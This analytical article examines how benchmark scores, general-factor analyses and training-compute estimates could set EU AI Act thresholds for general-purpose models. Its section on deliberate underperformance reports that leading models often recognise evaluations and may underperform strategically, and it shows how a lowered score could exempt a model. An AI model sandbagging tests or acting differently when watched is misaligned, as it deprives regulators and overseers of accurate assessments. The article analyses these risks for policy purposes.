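| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 puzzle sets | Factor analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance |
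| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75%, all loadings above 0.76 |
| Hardy and colleagues | Over 4,000 | 6 benchmarks | Factor analysis | Strong general factor plus one factor per benchmark |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | PCA | First component with 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others are shares of only the variance that the factors explain. PCA on a handful of benchmarks also gives higher figures than factor analysis would. Even so, most of these studies found a general factor that looks at least as strong as the one in people, though it is less clear what the factor represents.

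### Whether the general factor is weakening

Krakauer also asked whether the general factor changes as AI develops, using four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. Among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance. This share fell to 80% for models released in the next six months and 64% for later models. Krakauer attributes the fall to specialisation, especially the arrival of models trained to reason step by step.

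The 92% figure comes from eight models and the 64% figure from only four. Four models on four benchmarks can't produce more than three components, so the first would account for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. With a fifth benchmark, on graduate-level science, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the first two periods, but each figure comes from seven models.

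Rising scores, as well as specialisation, could explain the fall. Average scores on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. As models approach the maximum score, the differences between them shrink and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences, which lowers the correlations. When Krakauer pooled all 22 models with complete results on the four benchmarks, the first component still accounted for 93% of the variance.

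Krakauer also removed the general factor and examined the remaining correlations. Graduate-level science and competition mathematics were still positively correlated, as were school mathematics and coding, but seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. However, the method by itself produces almost exactly this average. The five benchmarks have about equal weight in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five remaining scores must add up to roughly zero. A high remaining score on one benchmark then requires low ones on others, so the average correlation has to be about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative, though 19 models is a small sample.

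### Size, dates and duplicates

Larger models, meaning those with more parameters (the values a model learns during training), tend to do better on almost every test. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rises strongly and consistently with the logarithm of model size. In Kearns's data, size statistically accounts for 47% of the variation in the largest factor, and controlling for size reduces the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48.

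Kearns argues that the dominant factor is an illusion and is really a proxy for size. The main evidence is a revised analysis that includes size and also converts the scores from percentages to a logarithmic scale based on the ratio of right to wrong answers. Three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, then replace the one with 72%. But when Kearns converted the scores without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and including size made little difference. The number of dimensions intelligence appears to have in these data depends on how the researcher records the same test results.

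A model's size may also be a cause of its general ability. If extra parameters make a model better at everything, the general factor is real and size is part of the reason for it. A regulator would then gain less from measuring the factor, since developers already know their models' size and how much compute they used.

Release dates have a similar effect, because later models are usually better at everything. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line trend over time accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance on each of the five benchmarks. Removing the trend lowers the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% among the 19 models, and all ten correlations stay positive, so general progress over time explains only part of the factor.

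Shared training data is harder to rule out. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers train them to do well on known benchmarks. A developer that collects more and better text may improve a model's scores in history, chemistry and coding at once. These scores would then correlate even if the model used unrelated methods for each subject. None of these studies can separate the effect of shared training data from that of a common ability.

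Benchmarks also become less useful once the best models all score above 90%, because the scores barely distinguish those models. Developers then stop reporting them. In Krakauer's full set of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, more than half of the scores are missing. Early models lack results on the newer tests and recent models lack them on the older ones, so researchers can't compare the first models with the latest on one fixed set of tests.

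Finally, many of the thousands of models on a leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals, so they are not independent test takers. Their makers trained an existing model a little further, blended several models, or stored the same model at lower numerical precision. Suppose a leaderboard held 1,000 near-copies of one strong model and 1,000 near-copies of one weak model. Any two benchmarks on which the strong model did better would correlate almost perfectly, and one component would account for nearly all the variance, even though the sample effectively contained only two models. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their models for this reason, while Hardy and colleagues adjusted for who had submitted each model.

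Hardy and colleagues' adjusted ranking by g agrees fairly well with the original leaderboard overall. About 90% of the models in the original top tenth stay there, but only one of the roughly forty models in the top 1% does. The Act's high-impact category depends on which models match or exceed the most advanced ones, so the law would rely most on the top of the ranking, which is its least stable part.

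### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the property it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two classic checks to AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other, and they should correlate less with tests of other abilities. If two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more with each other than with a geography quiz, they provide no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. A strong general factor thus makes it harder to show that a benchmark measures the skill it is named after.

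As a check, Hardy and colleagues randomly shuffled questions among the benchmarks. Their more flexible statistical models still fitted the shuffled data well, so a benchmark's name is only a partial guide to which questions belong together. Each of the six structures they tried also left some questions more closely related than it could explain. This may be because AI models respond in similar ways to a question's wording or format.

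Tests from human psychology may not measure the same thing in an AI model as in a person. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three such tests and gave them to ten models. In one, the test taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening boxes already known to be empty. People found it hard to remember which boxes they had opened, and their scores rose from 90% to 98% when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had this record but often failed to use it, especially when the boxes appeared only as an image. Across the tasks, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had a pattern of strengths and weaknesses similar to people's.

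Treating AI models as a population also raises a basic problem. Kearns points out that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the mix of models changes much faster than any human population. A model's g score can fall because a better model has joined the sample. On a scale that Krakauer built from the 19 models, the weakest, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0, GPT-4 scores 58 and the strongest scores 100. If a new model scored 150 on this scale, it would become the new 100, and GPT-4 would drop to about 39 without having changed.

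Adding new models can also change the weights. In Krakauer's five-benchmark analysis, adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, compared with one to three degrees for most other additions. The old and new weights are still almost the same, so this change, which Krakauer calls "The Great Rotation", would probably reorder only models that were nearly tied. With the original four benchmarks, no addition rotated the component by more than 0.6 degrees.

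### How the choice of tests decides the winner

Suppose that model A scores 90 on coding tests and 60 on knowledge tests, while model B scores 70 and 80. With two coding tests and one knowledge test, A averages (90 + 90 + 60)/3 = 80 and B about 73. With one coding test and two knowledge tests, A averages 70 and B about 77. Choosing the tests therefore has the same effect as assigning weights to coding and knowledge.

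Some proposals for a legal threshold use principal component analysis (PCA) to set the test weights, but this can make the problem worse. Suppose that, across many models, two tests of the same subject correlate at 0.9, coding and knowledge tests correlate at 0.5, and scores on every test have the same spread. With two coding tests and one knowledge test, the first component gives coding 72% of the weight, compared with 67% under equal weighting. This happens because PCA gives more weight to tests that correlate strongly with the others, and the two coding tests correlate strongly with each other.

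| Battery | Equal weights: A | Equal weights: B | PCA weights: A | PCA weights: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coding tests, one knowledge test | 80.0 | 73.3 | 81.6 | 72.8 |
| One coding test, two knowledge tests | 70.0 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 77.2 |

A broader battery reduces the problem. If a regulator used a hundred varied tests, adding one more coding test would hardly matter, which is probably part of why independently built human batteries agree so well. But someone would still have to decide what counts as varied. Most current benchmarks test tasks that people want language models to do, such as coding, mathematics and answering questions, and a general factor from these benchmarks may not extend to other abilities.

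Raven's matrices are a standard test of people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, in which the test taker finds the missing figure in a grid of patterns. Haznitrama and colleagues found that AI models' scores on an image version correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on general benchmarks. This is weak evidence because the correlation is based on at most ten models, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result would be surprising if the benchmarks measured a general intelligence like the human kind, but it may just mean that some models are bad at reading images.

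### A definition of AGI based on human abilities

Researchers can take a scale from human psychology instead of deriving one from AI models' scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. The definition relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human tests. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities at the bottom.

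Hendrycks and colleagues use this theory to derive ten areas, each worth up to 10 points. GPT-4 (2023) scores 27% in total and GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%.

| Area | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
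| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

This scale has two advantages over a g score computed from AI models. A model's result doesn't change when a competitor releases a better one, and a score of 100% represents a highly proficient, well-educated adult. But the equal weights are a choice. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose them to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

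GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every area, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights can determine whether GPT-5 reaches a legal threshold. If only the first four areas counted, GPT-5 would score 36 out of 40, or 90%, and GPT-4 would score 45%. A law with a threshold of 80% would cover GPT-5 under those weights but not under the original ones.

The scores also depend on who does the grading. The definition describes tasks and gives examples but has no fixed set of questions, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to produce their own estimates. Not fixing the questions helps keep the tests current and makes it harder to train a model on the answers, but it is a drawback for a legal threshold because the results may not be reproducible.

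*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accepts that psychologists developed the theory of human intelligence independently of any debate about AI, but treats the adaptation of the tests for machines, the scoring weights and the rule for passing as discretionary choices that evaluators should disclose. The theory may also not describe AI models well. Its categories come from correlations among people's test scores, and Ilić and Gignac couldn't make similar categories fit the scores of 591 models.

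The total also doesn't track danger closely. A model loses points if it can't keep a musical beat or draw circles quickly with a mouse, neither of which has much to do with the risks in the AI Act. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Pandemic AI" and "Cyberwarfare AI" separately from AGI, and say that such systems could arrive before or after it. They also warn that a total can hide a crucial weakness. A model could score 90% but be unable to store new memories, so they recommend reporting the scores for all ten areas.

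*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly uses profiles that compare an AI system with a sample of people on ten cognitive faculties. One possible standard is to beat the median person on all ten. This rule needs no weights between faculties, since strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. Evaluators would still have to combine several tests into a score for each faculty and choose the comparison group. The rule would also exempt a system with superhuman skill at chemistry and hacking if it had a below-median memory.

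### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence from AI evaluation. They point out that models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles don't match their popularity on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. They also argue that overlapping demands among tasks can explain why scores on different tasks correlate, as in Thomson's account of human g, so evaluators don't need to assume a hidden property called intelligence.

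They propose measuring generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This avoids the dispute about what g is, and it suits a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do. But somebody has to choose the distribution. Model A wins again if two-thirds of the tasks are coding tasks, and model B wins if two-thirds are knowledge tasks. The definition has the same form as universal intelligence, with the distribution of tasks in place of the weights from a reference machine. Testing a model on more tasks makes the estimate more precise, but doesn't make one distribution more correct than another.

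Dhar and colleagues add a second measure because two models with the same average can fail in different ways, one on easy tasks and the other on hard ones. They plot a model's success rate, ψ(h), against task difficulty, h, and calculate how widely its successes are spread around their average difficulty, h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

The generality score is 1/S. A model that succeeds up to a certain difficulty and then fails gets a higher score than one with the same average whose successes are more scattered.

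By itself, this score can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Suppose model C solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it, while model D solves every task up to difficulty 2. C's S² is 1/12, which gives a generality score of about 3.5. D's S² is 2/3, which gives a score of about 1.2. A threshold on this score alone could therefore apply to C and exempt D. A regulator would also need to consider the level of performance, and decide how to combine it with generality and how to measure difficulty.

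Legislators could also choose tasks that relate to a particular harm, such as attacks on computer networks. They could defend that choice publicly, but the score would measure skill at those tasks rather than general ability.

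## Proposals for a legal threshold based on benchmark scores

Regulators may use benchmarks to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the AI Act specifies no benchmarks or passing score. In October 2025, the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published six studies by outside experts on how to classify general-purpose models. Two propose ways to use test results to assign models to a legal category. The centre worked closely with the AI Office, the department that enforces the Act's rules for these models, but the studies express the experts' opinions and are not Commission policy.

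### A weighted score and a reference model

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a method for deciding which models have high-impact capabilities. An authority would follow four steps:

1. Choose a basket of benchmarks that cover different general abilities.
2. Run them on many models, from weak to strong, and use PCA to derive a weight for each benchmark.
3. Combine each model's results into one score with these weights.
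4. Compare that score with a reference model's. Models that score at least as high are in the class.

The suggested basket has six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 of hard mathematics problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The other two, SWE-Bench-verified and MLE-Bench, test whether a model can carry out longer software and machine-learning projects. Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four on 33 models to illustrate the method.

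The first principal component accounts for 69% of the variance and gives the four benchmarks almost equal weight, between 23% and 26% each. To get a model's score, we write its results as numbers from 0 to 1, multiply each by a fixed number, add the products and subtract 5.25. For GPT-4o, the products are:

| Benchmark | Multiplier | GPT-4o's result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
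| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results on it are closest together, so each percentage point separates more of them. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model a score of 0.

GPT-4o's products add up to 6.23, so its score is about 0.98 (0.993 with unrounded multipliers). The illustration uses GPT-4o as the reference model, and nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o itself, score at least as high. A plain average of the four results selects the same nine, so PCA adds little here.

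The choice of reference model matters much more. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. If the reference were o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two of the 33 models would be in the class. They leave the choice of reference to the authority, which would make it on legal, policy and risk grounds.

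### The early exit for weak models

Testing in stages would save money because weak models would not have to take every test. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests and would stay out of the class. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with minimum scores of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage would take the remaining tests, which include the expensive software projects. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer these percentages as examples.

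Nineteen of the 33 models would stop after MMLU-Pro. The proposal does not make clear whether a model exits the second stage by failing one of the two tests or only by failing both. Eleven models would remain under the first reading and 13 under the second.

An early exit also lets a single test exempt a model. One of the 19 is DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model that got only 49.9% because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this fault, and a regulator would probably notice it in such a well-known model. Deliberate failure could be harder to spot. OpenAI's o3-mini has the highest total in the illustration, 3.107, and got 79.2% on MMLU-Pro. If its developer had lowered that score to 64%, o3-mini would have left the procedure before anyone calculated its total, which would still have been about 2.71, far above GPT-4o's.

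### How stable the ranking is

Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data in several ways and compared the new rankings with the original using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch order |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 percentage points | 0.97 | 2% |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 4% |
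| Random noise of 10 points | 0.72 or 0.82 (the study prints both) | 14% or 9% |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 | 3% to 4% |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 | 6% to 10% |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 | 1% |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 | 9% |

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but most pairs consist of models that are far apart, such as o3-mini and Llama 2, and no reasonable change would reverse their order. The overall robustness therefore doesn't show that the method can reliably classify models close to the line, which a legal threshold has to do.

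Mistral Large is the closest model below it, scoring 0.942 against GPT-4o's 0.993. Four more correct answers on the 198-question GPQA-diamond would have put Mistral Large in the class. With the weights fixed, even the smallest noise level in the table would put it ahead of GPT-4o about 39% of the time.

Removing HumanEval has the same effect. On a plain average of the other three tests, Mistral Large scores 55.7% and GPT-4o scores 55.0%. Hobbhahn and colleagues suspect that HumanEval is already too easy to separate the best models, and they recommend that the authority review the benchmarks, the cut-off value and the test instructions every six months. A routine review could therefore bring Mistral Large into the class even if neither model had changed.

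Some of the data also look wrong. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly above o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled in a few missing results with statistical estimates, and this is presumably one of them. They call the illustration a proof of concept and say that a real version would need much more rigour.

### Deciding which models are general-purpose

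Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, address a question that comes earlier in the legal procedure: whether a model is general-purpose at all. Burden and colleagues start with 14 cognitive abilities, drawn partly from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and keep the four that they consider most relevant:

- attention and search
- comprehension and expression
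- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They acknowledge that a different selection could be defensible.

They reject simple averages of benchmark results because benchmarks differ in difficulty. Instead, they use a collection of more than 16,000 tasks. A language model has rated how much each task demands of each ability, following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked this process. A model's level in an ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. When evaluators measure one ability, they leave out tasks that demand more of another. For example, a model doesn't lose credit for arithmetic if it fails a simple calculation hidden in a very difficult text.

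Burden and colleagues also want to tie the levels to human performance. One person in ten could solve a level 1 task, and one in 1,000 could solve a level 3 task. Confirming level 5 directly would take about 100,000 participants, so they suggest testing people on easier tasks and extrapolating. A task's level would also depend on which people are chosen for the test, since a science question that stumps most of the public may be routine for graduates. The results Burden and colleagues report use the original difficulty levels, without this human calibration.

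### Averages, cut-offs and pass rules

The next step is to combine the levels into one decision. A model with levels of 4, 4, 4 and 4 has an average of 4 however we calculate it. A model with 5, 5, 5 and 1 also has an arithmetic mean of 4, but its geometric mean is 3.3 and its harmonic mean is 2.5, because a weak area lowers these averages more.

The 15 real models that Burden and colleagues analysed have fairly even abilities, so the type of average makes little difference. Six of them show the pattern.

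| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |

The cut-off value matters far more. With the arithmetic mean, eight of the 15 models count as general-purpose at a cut-off of 3.5, four at 4.0 and only one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues don't prescribe a value, but they write that 4.0 seems to capture the models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. In their table, however, GPT-4o falls just short of 4.0, while a much less famous model with 14 billion parameters passes. Few people would accept a definition of "general-purpose" that excluded GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

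An authority could also set a cut-off for each ability and count how many cut-offs a model meets. With a cut-off of 4, the uneven model with levels of 5, 5, 5 and 1 passes if the rule requires three of the four abilities, but fails if it requires all four. Burden and colleagues found that slightly changing the required number can reclassify several real models. They suggest three out of four as one possibility, since even the best models have occasional blind spots.

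Both methods therefore leave the authority with a similar list of decisions.

| Decision | Hobbhahn and colleagues | Burden and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What to test | Benchmarks in the basket | Abilities and tasks |
| How to combine results | Models used for PCA, or weights set by experts | Type of average, or number of passes required |
| What to compare with | Reference model | Group of people |
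| Where to draw the line | The reference model's score | A difficulty level |
| How to test | Prompts, tools and number of runs | Prompts, tools and other software |
| When to revise | Every six months | Periodically |

Once an authority has made these decisions, anyone with access to the models and tests can reproduce the classification. The classification still isn't observer-independent, because another authority could reasonably decide differently and get a different list of models.

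### Rules that move with the frontier

Instead of choosing a new reference model every six months, a regulator could set the threshold relative to the best current AI, so that it moves automatically. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" across many tests of general ability. The paper uses this definition to discuss which companies should undergo independent audits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a similar definition, which covers any general-purpose model that outperforms all the models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months.

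Such a rule updates automatically, but how many models it covers depends on the speed of progress. Brundage and colleagues note that very few systems would be in scope if scores rose more slowly, and that faster progress would bring in more. A developer also can't be sure in advance whether a planned model will qualify, since that depends partly on what competitors release. Brundage and colleagues concede that proxies such as computing power or revenue are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They add that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores, and suggest separate thresholds for particular risks.

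Applying the rule also requires converting differences in performance into years. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, so no single benchmark can be used for this conversion for long.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's own solution is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. It currently combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which resembles the way examiners compare students who sat different exams. The formula is:

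expected result = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer program estimates all these numbers together from a large table of results. If model A took only an old test and model B only a new one, the program can compare them using results from models that took both.

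Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses WeirdML and ARC-AGI as an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with a capability of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models better when their capability is close to 145.4, but gives less information about much weaker or stronger models.

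Epoch AI sets the scale by convention, placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and warns in its *FAQ* that the absolute values mean nothing by themselves. It holds that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this, arguing that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do for IQ. The dispute matters only for rules that depend on distances between scores.

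The index also shows how loosely "a year behind" can be interpreted. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. If a year means 0.55 points, the cut-off is 2.10. Nine of the 17 models they list qualify, and GPT-4.5 misses by 0.01. Because the rate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), eight or ten models could qualify instead.

Alternatively, a regulator could look up the best model that existed a year before GPT-5's release in August 2025. In the same list, that model is the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scores 1.81, and 12 models score at least as high. The two cut-offs differ because progress was unusually fast during that year, when companies introduced reasoning models. A law would have to specify which calculation to use.

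### Problems with using the index in law

There is good evidence that a single scale captures much of what benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, not much lower than the 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. But the scale misses some differences, and Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than their index scores predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four abilities, partly because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so one measure of difficulty can't suit both people and models.

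The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Companies that use the method with their own tests can also produce different scales. Anthropic has an internal version with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the company's documentation, reports that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

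Developers may object most to scores changing after the test. Epoch AI explains that new results for other models and benchmarks may slightly shift a model's score even if its own results stay the same. This is harmless for research, and the new estimate is probably better. But a company whose model is just below a legal cut-off could face new duties because someone else's model was tested. A law could avoid this by freezing the data on a certain date, though it would then need a rule for when to update them.

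### Saturation and contamination

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the highest possible result, and would then replace it. The highest possible result may be below 100% because the answer key is wrong for some questions. Even specialist benchmarks can contain many errors. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports this for a test of advanced mathematics.

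The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces the problem by linking old benchmarks to new ones, but it still needs tests that are hard enough. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its results are between 10% and 90%, so a model with almost perfect results on nearly every benchmark might get no score. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe a milder case, in which most of the benchmarks were below the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, making its score more uncertain. A threshold set relative to the frontier depends on the scores of the strongest models, so an error in the top model's score would change the threshold for every model.

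Contamination occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce the answers without working them out. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the benchmarks to be public if companies test their own models, but publishing them makes contamination more likely. They suggest the authority could add hidden questions or run private benchmarks. Burden and colleagues recommend replacing questions regularly or correcting the results statistically. Hidden tests are probably the stronger protection, but a company then can't check on its own whether its model crosses the threshold.

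### Deliberate underperformance

Companies usually want high benchmark results, but a legal threshold gives them a reason to want low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe two ways to get them. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or could test a capable model with poor prompts and tools. They propose several remedies:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, either to raise or to lower the results. Statistical analysis and whistleblowers would help to detect violations.
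- The authority prescribes the test procedure in detail.
- If the authority gets substantially better results with the methods a company says it used, the authority's results count.

They also expect a poor result to hurt a company's reputation with customers. This probably works for a flagship model whose developer advertises its scores. It is less convincing for a model near the threshold, where scoring a point or two lower would do little harm to the company's reputation and could spare it expensive duties. The authority's right to repeat the tests seems more useful, if it has the staff and access to do so.

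These remedies assume that any cheating is the company's idea. In 2026, developers and outside testers found that leading models often recognise, or at least suspect, that they are being evaluated. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave differently in each, though the finding doesn't prove that the models underperform on purpose. Brundage and colleagues expect AI systems to become more likely to underperform strategically as they grow more capable. A whistleblower couldn't report such behaviour if nobody at the company had planned or noticed it.

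### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

Even an accurate and honestly obtained capability score may be a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren (2025) agrees with Hacker and colleagues that a model can be dangerous without being at the frontier. He therefore proposes classifying models by both their general capabilities and their tendency to cause particular harms. Safety benchmarks would test for the four risks that the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

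This links the threshold to harm more directly than a general score can, but the tests are less mature. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity benchmarks fairly advanced and those for manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. He also warns that fixed tests can miss dangers that human experts would find by attacking the model.

To limit costs, he would give every model a cheap capability test and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a minimum capability, raised concerns in the quick check or were meant for high-risk uses would take the full safety tests. This partly brings back the problem he set out to solve. A model with poor general scores but unusual skill in biology could avoid the full tests if its developer didn't present it as a tool for high-risk work.

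### Adoption by December 2026

No authority appears to have adopted any of these methods by December 2026. Changing the existing compute threshold has been slow too. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it (*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, 2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

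Enforcement has nevertheless begun. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can consider benchmark results in individual cases without a fixed formula.

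## How compute thresholds have worked in law

Several laws already use training compute to decide which models face extra duties, while the benchmark formulas remain proposals. Measurements of training compute are nearly reproducible, but that does not establish how well they indicate a model's abilities or the harm it could cause.

### How to calculate training compute

When a language model reads a token, it multiplies each of its parameters by another number and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per parameter. During training, it takes about four more to work out how to adjust each parameter. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives a simple rule:

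training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same figure Epoch AI lists. This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but well below the 10^26 threshold in American rules.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the Joint Research Centre's outside studies, also describes a method that starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second. If the chips reach 40% of that speed, the total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. At 35% it is 9.1 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold.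 The company can look up the true percentage in its logs, but an outsider has to guess it.

The first method is easy to misapply to the many recent models that are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that has 1 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both the EU and the American thresholds. Using all 1 trillion parameters in the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26, twenty times as much, and wrongly place the model above both.

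### Which operations count

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes all computation used to improve a model before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that AI models produce). The Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers follow this broad approach and let providers use any estimation method they judge accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25.

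Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to the parameters of the deployed model, with specific exceptions. Preliminary experiments would presumably fall outside this definition. A company could then spend 5 × 10^24 FLOP on experiments and 8 × 10^24 on the final run and stay below the line, even if the experiments made the final run much more effective. Large AI companies do spend a lot of computation on finding the best training recipe, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

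Compute is harder to count when a small "student" model learns from the output of a large "teacher", a method called distillation, because the student's total may or may not include the teacher's training. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of training text takes another 10^24 FLOP, at two operations per parameter for each token. A student with 30 billion parameters then trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If only the text generation and the student's own training count, the student's total is 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP, far below that of Llama 3.1 405B. If the teacher's training also counts, the total is about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP, far above Llama's.

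The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, while the American rules also include integer operations. In *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, Heim (2024) advised the EU to write simply "operations", so that the threshold would still work if developers changed the kind of arithmetic they use.

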